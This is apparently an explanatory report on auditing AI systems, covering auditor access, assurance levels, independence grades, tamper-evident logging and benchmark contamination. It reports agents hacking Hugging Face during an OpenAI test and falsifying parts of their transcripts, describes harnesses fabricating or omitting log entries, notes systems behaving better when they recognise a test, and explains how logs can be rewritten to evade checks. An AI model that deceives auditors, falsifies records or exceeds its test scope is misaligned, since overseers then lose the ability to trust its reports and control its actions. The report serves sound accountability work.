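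*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. This is compatible with Casper's argument that black-box access is often not enough. The level of access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. If clinicians score a random sample of real letters, the hospital can judge whether 95 percent of summaries are free of serious errors, and seeing the model's weights would add little. To judge whether the tool could ever mix up two patients' details, the auditor would also want to read the code that keeps patients' data apart.

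In 2024, outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box. Auditors have since gained deeper access, but unevenly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, model internals or even basic documents about training. From February, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that this access included raw *chains of thought*, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared non-public information, such as how they use these models internally.

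OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises that summer, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and its staff answered questions. The investigators first thought a recurring label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The raw transcripts also needed checking, because agents had falsified small parts of some of them.

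### The developers' case for selective access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, favours narrower access. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting model weights and training data. Before receiving sensitive material, assessors should also show that they can keep it safe. The amount of access would depend on the task. An assessor repeating a developer's test may need the developer's documents and a nearly identical model, while one searching for new failures needs more time with the system.

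The security argument is serious because a thief who obtains a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Repeating every internal test also takes time and computing power, and may expose trade secrets. Some developers have even questioned whether deep access helps at all. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

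Casper and colleagues think developers can provide deep access without letting the weights leave their servers. An auditor can send programs to run on the developer's computers, perhaps after trying them on a mock model. Or the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Neither method is foolproof. For example, a remote auditor might request internal data that would allow someone to reconstruct the weights, so the parties need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, since it could then tune its system to pass them.

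Giving auditors only the access they need is a sensible security rule, but someone has to decide what they need. A developer that decides alone can steer the auditor away from its weakest system, even without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues would have an independent mediator resolve disputes over access quickly. If a company still refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

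### Four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to convey this. The levels are for *frontier* developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best available.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What the auditor still assumes | Ready (estimate of January 2026) |
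|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; an interface to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are true | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, some training logs, interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
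| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections, unannounced visits by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Nobody has a method of evasion that the designers of the checks don't know about | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

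Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and the dates they gave for reaching both depended on large investments starting soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

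An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but someone with more time or skill might still find that it can. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards, though they think it is worth more than a developer's self-assessment.

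The higher levels cover the whole company, because a developer has many systems besides its best-known product. A favourable report on a public chatbot may be accurate and still mislead readers if the company's staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards.

A single scale for time, access, scope and independence works best when all four rise together, but they often don't. At OpenAI, METR had raw transcripts and direct contact with staff, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But it was on site for only six days, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. No single level describes this investigation well, so a report that gives an AAL should also describe the access in detail.

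### Confirming that the tested system is the one in use

Black-box results reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor tests the same system that users get, although *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes them as guaranteed to do so. The model may stay the same while someone changes a filter, a search tool or the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift*. They also report that providers have switched to weaker or compressed models when their servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators.

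| Check | What it supports | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | The seller gives both systems the same name | That nobody has changed what is behind the name |
| Configuration record | The settings at one moment | That the live service uses them, or will tomorrow |
| System instructions | The standing text that the model receives | What memory, retrieved documents or user settings add to it |
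| List of connected tools | What the system can read or change | Whether a tool, or the data behind it, has changed |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Whether two systems behave differently on the chosen inputs | Differences on other inputs, or the cause of any difference |
| Hardware-backed attestation | Which code and settings ran on a particular machine | That every request went to that machine, or that the code works well |

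For the clinic-letter test, the auditor would ask for the first four items at the start and again at the end. The seller supplies all of them, so an independent check is also useful.

A language model can summarise the same letter differently each time, so an auditor comparing two systems' outputs has to compare frequencies. For example, the patient's medicines might come first in 30 percent of 400 summaries from the tested system and 40 percent of 400 summaries of the same letters from the live system. If the outputs are independent and the two systems are identical, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. If the figures were 30 and 33 percent, they would prove little, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Even a clear difference doesn't show whether the summaries have become less accurate. Clinicians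 would have to score new summaries to establish that.

An occasional substitution is easy to miss. If the seller sends 5 percent of letters to a cheaper model, and the auditor can always recognise that model's work, the auditor still needs about 60 randomly timed letters, by the rule of three, to be 95 percent sure of catching the substitution at least once. If the seller switches models only when the servers are busy, an auditor who sends letters only at night will never catch it. The auditor should spread the letters over the working day and send them from an ordinary customer's account, so the seller can't give them special treatment. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that watches for changes in a model's statistical "fingerprint".

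An *attestation* is a signed statement about what software a machine is running. In hardware-backed attestation, the software runs in a protected part of the processor, which computes a *digest*, a short string that changes if the software's code or settings change. The hardware signs a report containing the digest, and the auditor compares it with the digest of the version they tested. If the attested software also holds the only key for signing its outputs, the auditor can trace each signed output back to that version. The auditor still has to trust the hardware maker. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected hardware by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems not in commercial use.

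A record can also be incomplete even though its signature is genuine. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) describe a service that computes digests of public web pages. It had to exclude 82 of 3,413 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, it had stopped reading at exactly the software's size limit. Each digest was correct, but only for the part of the page the service had read. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, what population the record came from, and what it left out.

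### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a protocol for auditing AI agents that grades independence, whereas professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The protocol assigns scores from 0 to 3 to the auditor, the evidence and the *substrate* (the models, tools and hosting that the auditor's AI may share with the audited system).

| Grade | Auditor | Substrate | Evidence |
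|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records, with digests that an outside witness can confirm |
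| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. For example, a regulator-appointed auditor gets 3 for independence from the company, but the audit gets 0 overall if that auditor uses the company's own model to check the system's account of itself.

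The substrate grade matters because AI reviewers built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculation, each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults. Two fully independent reviewers would both miss only 1 percent. If shared components hide some faults from everyone, the share that escapes *k* reviewers is:

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Here γ is the share of faults that every reviewer misses, and q is each reviewer's chance of missing any other fault. With γ at 4.6 percent, two reviewers miss about 4.9 percent of faults, and a hundred still miss 4.6 percent. This value of γ is an upper estimate and comes from a study in which nine AI graders from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. Those graders were judging text, not auditing systems.

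Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare two audits of an agent that checks invoices. In the first, an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit would report 5.9 percent of the altered duplicate invoices that the first agent had missed, and would never detect an operator rewriting the logs. In the second, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed set of matching rules and attested records. They calculate that it would report 90 percent of the missed duplicates and 90 percent of the cases of log rewriting. None of these figures was measured, and the 5.9 percent depends on two assumptions, that 90 percent of a same-family reviewer's misses come from shared weaknesses and that an internal team reports 60 percent of the faults it finds.

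The AALs and these grades measure different things, since an auditor may have white-box access to everything and still rely on records that the developer could have rewritten. For the clinic-letter test, the hospital appoints and pays the auditor, and human clinicians score the summaries, so the first two grades could both be 3. But the seller controls the log showing which version wrote each summary, so the evidence grade is 1, which makes the overall grade 1 too. Ghanem and Al-Bander admit that the lowest-grade rule depends on how they divided each scale, because splitting one level in two could change an audit's grade even if the audit stayed the same. A report should therefore give all three grades.

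### Who pays and who controls publication

Most outside auditors of algorithms are hired by the company they audit. Making the fee independent of the result helps, but the auditor may still want the next contract. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, dependence is usually considered a concern when one client provides 10 to 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with equal fees from each client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent, which is difficult when there are so few frontier developers.

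Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay instead, or the money could come from an industry levy. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, at least about the harms they cover. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend one funding model, but wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

An investigator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR says several AI companies have given it access and credits for its research, and it needs their cooperation for future work. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its main findings. This disclosure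 helps readers weigh the report, but they can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public version. METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text says so. This statement is valuable, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

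Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, such as trade secrets and information that would help attackers. But a general right to delete non-public information also lets them delete embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and giving the public a redacted version or a summary. The company could correct factual errors, and the auditor would keep its objections on record.

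### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

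The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Those statements don't settle who is right, because neither side said publicly what information was at issue. An employee could also break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that involves talking to outside investigators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who saw them may be more guarded with the next evaluator. The researchers said they feared the communications about their firing had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing in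 writing, before the first interview, which employees may speak, what they may share and whom to ask when unsure. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels through which employees can tell auditors what the company has left out.

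## Keeping documents and logs that others can check

Someone may question the clinic-letter result long after the test. By then the seller will probably have replaced version 4.1, and the auditor and clinicians will have forgotten the details, so anyone checking the result will have to work from whatever records were kept.

### What a test record needs

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, sets out in *AS 1215* how much they must document. The file must let an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" understand what the team did and found, who did and reviewed the work, and when. If the file is incomplete, an oral explanation alone does not prove that the team did the work. The team must also keep any information on significant issues that contradicts its conclusions.

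AI testing has no equally settled rule. NIST observed in January 2026 that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping every input and output, including those of any AI grader, not just the average score. Testers should also record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact version of the test code, and all settings. The company matters because two providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities.

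The right-hand column below shows how a record of the clinic-letter test might look. The details are invented.

| Item | What to keep | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and date | The claim, method and decision rule, with proof of when the parties fixed them | Both parties signed on 15 June 2026; a law firm holds a copy |
| System | Version, provider, instructions and settings | Version 4.1; settings file saved on 1 July and 30 September, with no differences |
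| Data and origin | Where the cases came from and how the tester chose them | Hospital's list of 6,038 letters, fixed on 1 October; random draw of 400, using the lottery numbers of 3 October as the seed |
| Scoring | The guide, the scorers' roles and any code | Guide version 3; two clinicians, with a third for 19 disagreements; script for the Wilson interval |
| Raw outputs | Every output and every score | 400 letters and summaries; 819 score sheets |
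| Exclusions | Each case left out, and why | 46 scanned letters, removed before the draw and listed by number |
| Failed runs | Errors, timeouts and retries | Two timeouts; the tool produced both summaries on a second attempt |
| Deviations | Each departure from the plan, with its date and reason | One clinician fell ill on 14 October; a colleague scored letters 301 to 400 |
| Result | The calculation and the verdict | 388 of 400 passed; interval 94.8 to 98.3 percent; undecidable |
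| Sign-off | Who did, reviewed and paid for the work, and when | Auditor, 30 October; outside statistician, 3 November; hospital paid |

A *seed* is the number that starts a computer's random draw. Anyone with the list, the program and the seed can draw the same 400 letters again. A tester free to choose the seed could try several and keep a convenient sample, so this auditor took the seed from lottery numbers announced after the hospital had fixed its list.

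With this record, a stranger can challenge individual decisions. A critic might argue that a timeout is a failure even if the tool succeeds on the second attempt. Under that rule there would be 386 passes and an interval of 94.2 to 97.9 percent, and the verdict would not change. The critic could also check whether the replacement clinician was more lenient than the one who fell ill.

Repeating the test exactly is harder, because a language model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and the seller may have withdrawn the version tested. The saved summaries are therefore the most valuable part of the file. New clinicians can rescore them without access to the tool.

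Records of discarded attempts matter most when testers adjust the system or its instructions as they go. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of the instructions on the same 100 questions, and the model has an 80 percent chance of getting any question right with each version. The best of the 20 scores will be about 87 percent on average, just by luck. A reader who sees only the best run can't tell that luck raised the score. The International Network therefore recommends that testers adjust the settings on one set of questions and report results on another, record the settings they tried and dropped, and label each run as debugging, development or final.

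### Model cards and system cards

Developers rarely publish this much. They usually publish a *model card*, which describes a model's intended uses, training, and test results, or a *system card*, which also covers the safeguards and other parts of the product around the model. Cards are a good place to find claims and admitted weaknesses. Sivesind and Winje's web page, which served as a model card, gave the poor results on general text that Workado left out of its advertisements.

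A model card gives the developer's own account of performance, usually without the raw outputs a reader would need to check it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, from sources that included model cards, leaderboards and company blogs. It found that 96.5 percent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the limit on the answer's length. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders provided 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers provided none.

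For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. A single published score may therefore depend heavily on who ran the test and how. The benchmark's name can also be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues trace a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to one outside firm's run of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark.

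The study covers only what organisations made public, so a missing setting doesn't prove that the developer failed to record it. An auditor with access can ask for the underlying file, and if the developer can't produce it, the score on the card is an unsupported claim.

### What NIST's draft would cover

The draft US standard *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is meant to make cards more uniform by providing templates for describing datasets and models to the public. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST plans to submit a revised version to a standards body, which may change it further. Using the standard would be voluntary.

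The basic template for a model has eight fields, including intended use, training, evaluation and governance, but only the field that identifies the model is required. A more detailed default profile recommends publishing evaluation methods and results, but makes outside evaluations, uncertainty estimates and a cryptographic signature of the model optional. A card that omits recommended fields still conforms, so a developer could truthfully claim conformity without publishing any test results. A certification scheme built on the standard could make the recommended fields compulsory.

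The draft covers models and datasets but not whole systems. For the clinic-letter tool, a conforming card would describe the language model but not the seller's instructions to it, any filter that checks the summaries, or the step at which a clinician approves them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that researchers have already proposed several ways to document systems. Amironesei and Dunietz consider those practices less mature, and found no principled way to include some components without including them all.

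The objection is strong for anyone auditing a product, since a hospital buys the whole tool. But a system template would not make the documents more trustworthy, because the draft recommends that they be accurate and based on evidence but provides no outside check that they are. The draft may be most useful to an auditor if it leads developers to identify versions consistently, since the auditor could then at least tell which model a card describes.

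### How a tamper-evident log works

A card or a test file describes a system at one time. For claims about what a system did over several months, auditors depend on logs, which the operator could alter afterwards. *Tamper-evident* logging doesn't prevent alterations, but it makes them detectable. For the seller's log of summaries, it would work in four steps:

1. Hashing. For each entry, the software computes a digest, which changes completely if anyone changes one character of the entry. A good hash function, the formula that produces digests, makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same digest.
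2. Chaining. The software combines each new digest with the result for the previous entry and hashes the two together.
3. Signing. The software signs the latest link with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed it.
4. Checkpointing. At agreed times, the seller sends the latest signed link to another party, such as the hospital, which keeps it.

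If *e₁*, *e₂* and *e₃* are the digests of the first three entries and H is the hash function, the links are:

c₁ = H(e₁)

c₂ = H(c₁ + e₂)

c₃ = H(c₂ + e₃)

The plus sign means joining the strings end to end. Suppose entry 2 shows that an older version of the tool wrote a summary, and an employee of the seller changes "4.0" to "4.1". That changes *e₂*, which changes *c₂* and every later link. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the entries gets a different *c₃* and knows that someone has altered the log.

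An employee who controls the logging software can get round the first three steps by recalculating every link after the change and signing the new chain with the real key. The new log will pass every test that uses only the log. The checkpoint stops this because the hospital still holds the old *c₃*, but it protects only the entries made before it. With about 2,000 letters a month, monthly checkpoints would leave up to 2,000 entries open to rewriting at any time, and daily ones about 100.

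A signature is reliable only if the key stays secret and the signing method is hard to break. Methods become easier to break over time, so a log kept for many years may need to be signed again with a newer method.

A checkpoint can also prove the date of a test plan. If the parties don't want the law firm to read the plan, they can give the firm only its digest. Anyone who later sees the plan can recompute the digest and confirm that the text existed on 15 June and has not changed since.

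### Events that nobody recorded

Hashes, signatures and checkpoints protect a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the entries. They don't ensure *completeness*, meaning that every event has an entry. If the seller's software never logs the letters it failed to summarise, the hash chain has no gap, because no entry was removed.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with AI agents that write computer code. The software that runs an agent, called a *harness*, carries out the agent's tool requests and also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

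Logs also lose events without any such interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request per reply. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single request, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It left replies out of the log for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although the logs looked complete and contained nothing false.

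Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. In another part of the study, the researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. One AI reader flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered logs, but also 42 percent of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the originals.

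The researchers succeeded by keeping a second log outside the harness that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model. A program compared the two logs, flagging entries missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as fabrications. In tests with rules fixed beforehand and a model that wasn't used to develop the method, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6 percent. The tasks were short coding jobs on machines the researchers controlled, so the method may be harder to apply in an ordinary company.

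None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. At best, three keep an append-only log, which the framework itself writes. A buyer who wants an independent record will therefore have to arrange one.

For the clinic letters, the hospital's own list already serves this purpose, and the comparison works in both directions. A log entry with no matching letter may come from a test run or may be fabricated.

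### The claim that a person approves every email

Zhao and colleagues use a fictional firm to work through what such records can prove. The firm has an AI agent that summarises documents and emails them, and it claims that "a person approves every external email". The researchers make this claim auditable by tying it to a written policy for March 2026. Under the policy, each email with an attachment to an outside address needs a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

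Three systems keep separate records. The agent logs what it did, the authorisation server logs the permissions it grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, logs deliveries. What the auditor can conclude depends on which of these records exist and whether they agree.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable: settings don't show which emails went out |
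| B | The server logged an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway a delivery at 10:02:15; all three records agree on recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address; someone had clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
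| E | The agent's signed, chained log verifies and has three emails; the gateway has four | The fourth email is undecidable |

States C and D differ only in whether the server's log is complete. The auditor finds no grant in either state, but can conclude that none existed only in C, because in D a grant may have been recorded in the hour missing from the log.

State E shows why an auditor needs an independent record that covers every action in scope. Without the gateway's log, nobody would have known about the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that it didn't log, the agent's log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably tell which of these happened.

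The click in State C isn't enough because an approval has to be tied to the details of the action. The agent's own software recorded the click, and the click wasn't tied to a recipient or attachment. The employee may well have meant to send that email, but the policy required a grant. A firm can meet this condition without a separate approval for every message, because one grant can list several documents for one recipient. Grouping documents this way may also reduce the risk that people approve requests without reading them. Neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood.

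State E also illustrates the third condition, that auditors check completeness separately from integrity. The agent's log passes every cryptographic test but records one fewer email than the gateway's log.

Even without State C, supporting the claim would require a matching grant for every March delivery and good reason to believe that no email could bypass the gateway.

### The assumptions behind the proofs

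Zhao and colleagues also prove that no sound method can label such a claim "supported" if any of these conditions is missing. A method is *sound* if it labels only true claims "supported" and only false claims "contradicted".

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with valid grants. In the other, it sends the same two and a third with no grant, which it leaves out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees identical records in both cases, but the claim is true only in the first. Either definite verdict would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only sound answer is "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures are identical too. Likewise, if only the agent records approvals, the auditor can't tell whether a person approved an email.

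The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its records but never invents one.
- Independent record-keepers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- An approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner.
- A log described as complete contains every event of its kind for the period.

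The first assumption is doubtful, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent a sentence. But the impossibility results hold without it, because allowing inventions only adds histories that the auditor can't rule out. The findings of violation are less secure. In State C, the agent's own log links the email to the agent, but a software fault could have created that entry. Invented entries are still a smaller worry than omitted ones, because a firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

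Independence is a bigger problem in practice, because all three systems belong to the same firm. Separate teams run them, which protects against a faulty agent or a dishonest team, but not against a manager with authority over all three. A customer worried about the whole firm would need a record from outside it, such as the recipients' own mail logs. A stolen password would break the assumption about approvals.

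The three conditions are also necessary but not sufficient to prove the claim, because the agent might reach the internet by a route that the gateway doesn't cover.

### What to keep and what to delete

Logs should be kept because, in State D, losing one hour of them left the auditor unable to judge an email. Under the version of AS 1215 that takes effect on 15 December 2026, auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report and keep it for seven years, or longer if the law requires. After the 14 days, they may not delete anything, but they may add material if they record the date, a name and the reason. For AI products, a sensible minimum is to keep records for as long as anyone is likely to rely on the claim, plus time for disputes. The law also sets retention periods for some AI systems' records.

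The reasons to keep less are equally good. The clinic-letter file contains 400 people's medical details, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that documentation work can copy sensitive data to places with weaker access controls, or let staff identify people in data meant to be anonymous.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. In the email case, the gateway should record the recipient, the time and the attachment's digest, but not the attachment. The auditor then can't later check a different claim, such as that no email disclosed a client's name, so the parties have to decide which claims matter before they decide what to log.

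Replacing personal data with digests may not hide it, because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. A ten-digit patient number has only ten billion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in under a minute. The usual remedy is to add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. When the retention period ends, the seller deletes the entry and its random value but keeps the digest. Others can still verify the chain, because its links depend only on the digests, but nobody can use the digest to identify the patient.

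For the clinic letters, the auditor's file could hold the letter numbers, score sheets and digests, while the letters and summaries stay in the hospital's own records. A later examiner with permission could retrieve them and use the digests to confirm that nobody has changed them. This works only if the hospital and the seller agree to keep the letters and summaries until then.

Trade secrets and test questions raise a similar problem, because publishing them can do harm even when a record of them is needed. Published questions can end up in a later model's training data and make the test useless. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the same International Network, recommends being as open as possible by default but varying the detail by audience. The public gets the purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Trusted bodies such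 as regulators can see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer gets the details of any weaknesses it has to fix. If the questions must stay private, evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked them, and publish a few artificial examples.

To stop a seller from hiding bad results this way, an independent examiner can see the full file and publish a list of what the seller withheld and why. In the clinic-letter test, the seller might reasonably withhold its instructions to the model from the public report, but not the number of summaries that failed.

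## Checking that test results carry over to real use

The record of the clinic-letter test describes how version 4.1 handled letters from July to September 2026, but the hospital wants to know how the tool will handle next year's letters. Even a well-documented and correctly calculated result can be a poor guide to future performance. The table lists five common causes of this problem, with a sign of each and a remedy.

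| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test questions | The system knows details the test didn't give it, or does worse on new questions of the same kind | Use new or withheld questions |
| Selective reporting | The developer tried many versions and published one score | Retest the chosen version on new cases |
| Special test conditions | Results in use differ from results in the test | Report the conditions, and test under ordinary ones |
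| Recognition of the test | The system mentions a test, or behaves better when it does | Build tests from real cases, and check records of ordinary use |
| Change after the test | Inputs, outputs or error rates move away from those in the test | Keep sampling, and retest after updates |

### Leaked test questions

*Contamination* means that a model's training data included questions or answers from the test. The model may then repeat an answer it has seen instead of working one out. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of new problems but 95 percent of those it saw in training. If a fifth of the test was in its training data, it will score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95 = 75 percent.

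SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard test of AI coding. In each problem, a model gets a description of a fault in one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the repair. The model tries to fix the fault, and hidden tests check its work. But the original repairs are also public, and AI developers often train models on public code, so a model may have seen the answers in training. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

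To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, over 15 turns. An AI judge graded how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. The post gives examples but not how often this happened, so a reader can't use it to correct a model's score.

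GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. On a 500-problem test, 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (6.0 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). The model may have guessed some of the 31 solutions, but leaks could plausibly account for much of what looked like recent progress.

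These problems were almost impossible because the tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent). In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a detail such as a particular function name, so they rejected correct solutions that lacked it. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1 percent had different faults.

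If a model that hasn't seen the benchmark's problems or solutions beforehand can't solve those 82 problems, its score can't exceed about 84 percent. A model that scores higher has probably seen some of the problems or solutions. The audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, so the 59.4 percent fault rate applies only to the problems it did cover, and OpenAI may have missed tests that accept wrong solutions.

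OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for the time being. OpenAI's probe also found some leaks in that benchmark, but they were rarer and less serious, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word.

Answers can also leak during a test if the model can search for them online. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice for this reason. The Princeton team had to block such access in its tests of agents.

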